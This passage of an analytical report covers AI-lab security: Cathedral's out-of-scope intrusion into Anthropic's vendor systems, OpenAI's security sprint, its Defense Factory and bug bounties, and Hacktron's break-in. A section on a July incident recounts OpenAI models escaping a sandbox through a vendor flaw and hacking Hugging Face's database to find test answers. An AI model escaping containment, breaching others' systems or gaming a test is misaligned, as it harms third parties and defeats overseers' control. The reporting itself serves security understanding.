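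The law is also unclear about researchers who have permission but break its conditions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police sergeant who had looked up a license plate in a police database for money, the Supreme Court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to access. The Court treated access as either allowed or not, but left open whether a written rule can deny it or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can. If Anthropic's program covered the vendors' products, Cathedral could argue that reading too many files broke the terms but not the law. If the program did not cover them, Cathedral would have needed someone else's permission to access them at all.

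#### Lawsuits

A vendor could still sue, because Anthropic's promise not to sue binds only Anthropic. The act allows private lawsuits by anyone whose losses reach $5,000 within a year, and losses include the cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion. Hiring outside investigators for a few days would easily cost more than that.

Bug bounties can't offer much more. Disclose.io, a project that provides standard legal wording for such programs, has a clause for researchers whom a third party takes to court. The organization promises to "take steps to make it known" that the researcher complied with its policy, according to the version in Nordic Institute's *Safe Harbor*. That might help in court, but it doesn't give the researcher the third party's permission. Anthropic's May terms don't include this promise.

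Anthropic's rule for its own researchers is consistent with its complaint. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* applies to flaws that the company finds in open-source software, which anyone may inspect, and in closed-source software that it has "appropriate authorization" to study. Tangermann notes, however, that several leading AI developers have admitted this year that their models escaped from test environments and got into other organizations' systems.

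#### The case for testing vendors anyway

Real attackers aren't bound by a test's scope. If a company's weakest point is a vendor's product, a test that excludes vendors will miss it and may leave the company overconfident. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral got in only after it moved beyond Anthropic's software, so a tester who followed the rules strictly might have reported that the company's systems were secure.

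This is a good argument for including vendors in tests, but not for doing so without asking them. A clumsy test most endangers the vendor's other customers, who haven't agreed to it and may never hear of it. A company can ask its vendors to take part in a joint test, or include a right to test in its contracts. Both take longer than 12 hours, and a small customer may not have the bargaining power, but Anthropic probably does.

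### Vendor risk

An unnamed Trump administration official, quoted by Tangermann, saw the episode as a warning about espionage, saying that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The conclusion is reasonable, but it gives Cathedral a little too much credit. Chinese state hackers have broken into foreign companies for decades, and there is no reason to assume they lag behind a new startup. The episode is more useful as evidence about Anthropic, whose systems had a way in that an outsider could find within days.

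Alex Stamos reviewed the draft and judged the problems significant. Tangermann cites unnamed experts who see a glaring gap in how AI developers manage their software vendors.

Anthropic had already had one such case in 2026, involving its restricted Mythos model. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their access to Anthropic's services to get into the protected environment around Mythos, then let colleagues use it too, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident had spread beyond the contractor's environment.

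The contractor's worker misused legitimate access, while Cathedral exploited software flaws from outside. But in both cases, the weak point was another company that Anthropic relied on, and better security in Anthropic's own code would not have been enough. Two cases can't show whether Anthropic is worse at this than other companies, most of which have never had a well-funded startup test their security and a newspaper report the results.

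OpenAI had a similar breach in September. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke in using an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Yildirim writes that the flaws exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Cathedral's result is less remarkable given that three people with a commercial model had done something comparable a month earlier. The earlier breach also makes the officials' worry more credible, because the leading labs' defenses had now failed against two small teams.

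Cathedral's draft report goes further, claiming that flaws in everyday business software "can compromise the infrastructure of even the most advanced organizations". The word "infrastructure" overstates what happened, since the confirmed access was to business systems. The general point is sound, though it also suits Cathedral, which sells AI security.

The flaws may matter more to other companies than to Anthropic. Anthropic said it had no evidence of anyone besides Cathedral exploiting them, but it can speak only about its own accounts. If the flaws were in the vendors' code, other customers were exposed too, and some will have weaker monitoring. Whether they were in danger depends on how quickly the vendors fixed the flaws, and no vendor has publicly said it has fixed them.

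### Theft of models

Officials most fear that a foreign government could steal an advanced model or learn how to build one. Yildirim describes their concern as one about trade secrets, which could let Chinese developers match and perhaps surpass Anthropic's models. The episode provides no evidence that Cathedral could have stolen a model. Sales and hiring software has no reason to contain model weights, which are on the computers that train and run the models. A thief would have to reach those computers and move hundreds of gigabytes or more out of them unnoticed. Cathedral has not publicly claimed to have done any of this.

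That doesn't prove the weights were safe, because a spy could use business systems as a first step toward them. Staff sometimes paste passwords into chat, account records show whom to impersonate, and salary lists show who might be open to a bribe. Cathedral's test ended when Anthropic cut off its access, so it is weak evidence of how far a patient intruder could have gone in six months.

Even without stealing the weights, a competitor with plenty of computers could gain a lot from knowing which training methods worked and which failed, and engineers discuss such things in chat. If the Slack messages did concern advanced models, the episode supports this part of the officials' fear better than any other. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether those messages contained technical detail or only something like a launch date.

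Only Anthropic has said that the weights, source code and Claude conversations were untouched, and it had an obvious reason to make the break-in sound small, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. It had applied to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange, and it filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, a week after the story broke. But investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important before a share sale, and regulators can act against it, so lying about stolen models would have been very risky. The specific denial is therefore more trustworthy than vague phrases such as "limited set", which would be true of almost any break-in.

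## What did OpenAI bring Cathedral in to do?

OpenAI asked Cathedral's researchers to use OpenAI's own models to attack OpenAI's systems during its next security sprint, working alongside its staff. The 2 November announcement is short, but OpenAI has published much more about its previous sprint, which gives a fair idea of what Cathedral is joining.

OpenAI wrote that the sprint would bring "new researchers and security partners" together with its own teams. The plural "partners" suggests that Cathedral won't be the only outside company there, though OpenAI named no other. Cathedral's part is to "challenge our defenses". Kliger's statement mentions testing fixes as well as finding weaknesses. Testing a fix takes more trust, because the firm has to know what was wrong and how the client tried to repair it, whereas it can look for weaknesses while knowing almost nothing about its target.

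OpenAI described the arrangement as "partnering" with Cathedral, while Wright's headline describes it as hiring. Neither company has mentioned payment. OpenAI can specify in advance which systems Cathedral may test and how, so the permission for this work is clearer than it was for Cathedral's disputed test of Anthropic.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI explained the sprint by pointing to "recent incidents across the industry". Two of them, both in July 2026, involved its own systems.

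The first began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI gave them a set of problems called ExploitGym and reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from writing attack code. The models were in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got out by exploiting a flaw in another vendor's software that OpenAI was running internally, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The vendor hadn't known about the flaw. The models then went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

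*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and worked their way to the production database that held the solutions. Hugging Face shut them out two days later. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, then disclosed it on 16 July, when it did not yet know who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the intruders were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model.

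OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, though Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. By then OpenAI was also changing its defenses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, AI systems now do the first check on almost all of OpenAI's security alerts, and its models search its systems for possible attack paths, such as excessive permissions and unintended connections. OpenAI has since given Cathedral a similar job, so Cathedral is adding to work that was already under way.

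The second July incident was the break-in by the Indian firm Hacktron, which OpenAI has also since taken on as a tester.

### The PHP flaws

The October scare was about PHP, a decades-old programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites, according to Wright. Calif, a security firm, found a critical flaw in it using GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. Governments and other organizations took websites offline while they installed the fix.

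The public alarm came late in the process. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October describes two months of preparation by a coalition of researchers, security companies and the volunteers and staff who maintain PHP. The maintainers led work on the fixes, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the flaws became public. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reported that OpenAI then drew up a five-stage plan for later cases, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

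Wiz's discovery is worrying for OpenAI. If two friendly teams can find the same flaw within weeks of each other, a hostile team might find it too, and nobody would hear about it. OpenAI can't assume a weakness is safe just because its own staff found it first.

OpenAI had already started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits on 22 June, although Wright's account gives the impression that it began as a response to the PHP flaws. When OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduced the program that month, Trail of Bits had engineers on 19 open-source projects. They had found hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches accepted. An engineer checked every finding before it went to a maintainer, because the models also produced many false reports. The program repairs widely used software, whereas the sprint with Cathedral is for OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI hasn't named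 Cathedral as a partner in Patch the Planet.

### The previous sprint and the Defense Factory

OpenAI called its previous sprint a "code red" and mobilized more than 250 people from its security, product and research teams to cover more than 100 service areas, according to its *The defender’s window is closing*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) adds that a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part. Thibault Sottiaux, who heads OpenAI's core products, said the work took priority over everything except what the business needed to keep running.

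The sprint grew into what OpenAI calls the Defense Factory, a permanent operation in which AI agents do much of the finding and fixing. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, the Japanese edition of the same page, breaks it into five steps:

1. *Inventory.* Staff and agents map the company's systems and record which team is responsible for each.
2. *Discovery.* Agents scan and analyze the systems, and bring in findings from the security tools that OpenAI already uses.
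3. *Validation.* Agents try to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy of the system. If they can't, it may be a false alarm.
4. *Ownership.* Each confirmed finding goes to the team that has to fix it, and someone follows up.
5. *Verified repair.* The team writes a patch and installs it, and then the flaw gets another test.

The agents also keep shared notes on each system so they can focus on what has changed in the next round. People set the limits, handle exceptions and review the changes that could do the most damage.

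Much of the difficulty was clerical. At first, staff had to work out by hand which team owned each problem. After OpenAI made its records usable by the agents, teams accepted responsibility for 90.6% of the findings they received. The agents also rated too many flaws as severe, and their ratings varied with their instructions. Duplicates were so common that OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until it could filter them better. It eventually identified 37% of findings as duplicates.

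OpenAI says that it resolved 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. Many of these were probably known already, since the teams started on urgent problems before they had finished the inventory, while OpenAI's Codex agent was gathering earlier findings into a single list. OpenAI also published a chart of five weeks of such fixes, but cautions that a finding may be marked complete or resolved without anyone independently checking the installed fix. Some of the flaws counted as fixed may therefore still be open, for example if an engineer patched one copy of a service and missed another.

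The fifth step is supposed to catch this, and outside testers could be most useful there because people who didn't write a fix have less reason to believe it works. If Kliger's phrase about testing fixes is accurate, Cathedral could take a sample of the problems OpenAI's teams marked as complete and attack them again. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Cathedral will do this, or that it will work inside the Defense Factory at all.

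### The new bug bounty

OpenAI announced the sprint together with higher rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The largest possible payout is now $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Finding | Base award | Maximum with bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or Codex | Up to $30,000 | Not given separately |
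| Exceptional critical finding | Up to $100,000 | $172,000 |

Bonuses can thus add as much as $72,000 to the largest base award. A high-quality report, with a reliable demonstration of the flaw, multiplies the base. A loyalty program with five tiers pays more to people in the higher tiers. OpenAI will also run short campaigns with extra money for testing new features, and Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, a German summary written with AI assistance, counts those bonuses towards the ceiling too. (The campaigns aren't a completely new idea. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*, from March 2025, offered limited-time bonuses for particular kinds of report.)

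OpenAI said that it was "more than quadrupling" its rewards for critical findings. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings did more than quadruple on average, but that average doesn't show how much the rewards rose for critical flaws alone. The top base award is still $100,000. OpenAI's phrase confused some of the coverage, and Wright guessed incorrectly that it might refer to the March 2025 increase to $100,000.

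This matters more to ordinary researchers than the headline sum, because few people will ever find a $100,000 flaw but many report medium ones. OpenAI is also paying the difference on awards from the 30 days before the announcement.

Neither company has said whether Cathedral can claim bounties for what it finds in the sprint. OpenAI would have good reason to rule that out, because a firm working with its engineers' help would have an unfair advantage over everyone else in the program.

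### Hacktron

On 6 November, four days after the Cathedral announcement, OpenAI announced that it would also work with Hacktron. The two projects are separate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron has the narrower task of assessing whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services.

Hacktron had already broken into OpenAI's systems on 25 July, although the break-in did not become public until September. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers first took control of OpenAI's user forum, which ran on another company's software, Discourse, and let people log in with their OpenAI accounts. They then used a mistake in OpenAI's login system to reach employees' ChatGPT accounts, one of which gave them access to OpenAI's internal code. They submitted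 a harmless proposed change to the code as proof, told OpenAI and stopped. The break-in took less than 72 hours, and OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after their first report.

OpenAI paid them $6,500. It also stated that its bug bounty had explicitly excluded the forum, and that the money was for the flaw in its own login system. (The award dates from 1 September, too early for the back pay.)

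| | Cathedral | Hacktron |
|---|---|---|
| Task at OpenAI | Find weaknesses during a sprint; test fixes, according to Kliger | Test connections to outside services |
| Best-known break-in | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, July |
| Way in | Vendors' business software | A forum on a vendor's software, then OpenAI's login system |
| The target's view | Out of scope | Forum out of scope, login flaw worth paying for |
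| Account of the work | A draft report that the press has quoted | A detailed public article with a timeline |

The division of labor is slightly odd, because the one break-in Cathedral is known for went through outside vendors' products, yet OpenAI has given the project on outside services to Hacktron. Cathedral's sprint may also cover vendors, but OpenAI hasn't said so. Hacktron's qualifications are also much easier to check, because the details of how it got in are public.

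OpenAI's response to Hacktron shows one way Cathedral and Anthropic could have resolved their argument. OpenAI could reject part of the work as out of scope and still pay for the useful part, then bring the same people back under an agreement. It helped that Hacktron had stopped early and published an account of what it did.

### What the two companies haven't disclosed

OpenAI hasn't said when the sprint will start, how long it will last, or how many people Cathedral will send. Neither company has published the fee, a list of systems in scope, or any results. Readers can infer little from the lack of results, since companies usually keep security test results private, at least until they have fixed the flaws.

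The announcement doesn't say how much access Cathedral will get, which is its most important omission. OpenAI could give Cathedral's researchers no more access than a stranger has. It could give them an ordinary employee's account, to imitate an attacker who has stolen a password. Or it could show them source code and network plans, which would let them find more flaws in the same time but would also teach them far more about OpenAI. The announcement is consistent with all three, though the phrase "alongside our teams" suggests more access than a stranger has.

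OpenAI also hasn't said whether Cathedral will keep access to its models after the sprint. Access granted only for the sprint would presumably end with it. But OpenAI has a separate program that lets approved security companies use its cyber models in commercial tools and client projects. If Cathedral has joined that program, or does later, it could use the models for other customers.

If OpenAI publishes results, the number of flaws won't mean much without context. Readers would learn more from knowing how many of Cathedral's confirmed findings were new to OpenAI, and how many fixes failed when Cathedral attacked them again.

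### Is it wise to let Cathedral in?

OpenAI can already find software flaws in bulk without outside help. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published two days after the Cathedral announcement, describes an automated system that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and wrote patches for them. Each flaw could give somebody with limited access to a machine more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. A small outside team using the same models is unlikely to do better at searching code, and it may well find flaws that OpenAI's agents have already found.

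Outsiders are more useful where a weakness spans several systems. Hacktron's route went through an image-processing component, a forum run by another company, OpenAI's login system and finally an employee's account. Each part had a different owner, and someone responsible for only one might not have seen the danger. The Defense Factory sends every finding to a single responsible team, which is sensible for repairs but makes this kind of problem easier to miss.

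An outside team can also make a known problem much harder to ignore by breaking in. Managers can put off a warning from employees for years. Reuters reported on 3 November, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that employees had taken security concerns to senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in 2022. According to EconoTimes' summary, the sources said that staff with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of projects they weren't working on, and that nobody regularly reviewed the security of the environments used for testing models. The sources also said that more controls would take engineering time and slow the work. OpenAI replied that it restricted access to sensitive work, that its main code repository didn't hold all its code or any model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

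Both partners also have a commercial motive. OpenAI sells cyber defense through Daybreak and is offering $1 billion in credits to defenders. A sprint in which the company that got into Anthropic uses OpenAI's models is good advertising for both. That gives them a reason to describe the test as a success, though it doesn't make the test less real.

However, Cathedral reportedly wants government contracts for offensive operations. Any security testing firm learns its clients' secrets, and most clients accept this because the firm has no use for those secrets beyond writing its report. A company that also breaks into networks, or equips people who do, might have another use for them.

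The danger is smaller for flaws in OpenAI's own code, because OpenAI can fix them itself, and they are then useless to an attacker. Flaws in vendors' software are a bigger concern, because they stay useful to an offensive operator until the vendor has fixed them and its customers have updated. OpenAI told the vendor about the flaw that let its models out in July, and it could require Cathedral to report any flaws it finds to the vendors responsible.

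Holding notes on OpenAI's weak points would also make Cathedral a tempting target for foreign intelligence services, whatever its own plans were. As a young company, it would probably be an easier target than OpenAI. The same applies to Hacktron.

OpenAI can reduce these risks. The Defense Factory runs its agents in temporary, isolated environments, supplies credentials through a central system and records what happens on each machine. If Cathedral's researchers worked only there, they could attack copies of OpenAI's systems without taking code back to their own computers, and OpenAI would have a log of what they did. The tests would be less realistic, because a copy doesn't contain the forgotten accounts and odd connections that make a real network vulnerable. For tests of the live network, OpenAI would have to rely more on the contract, which could also bar the people who work on OpenAI's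 systems from offensive projects.

With those limits, the partnership looks worth the risk. OpenAI's agents are already fixing flaws faster than anyone is independently checking the fixes, and an outside team with a motive to show that the fixes fail is a good remedy. Without those limits, OpenAI would do better to give Cathedral only the access any outsider has and leave the deeper work to a firm that doesn't want to sell attacks.
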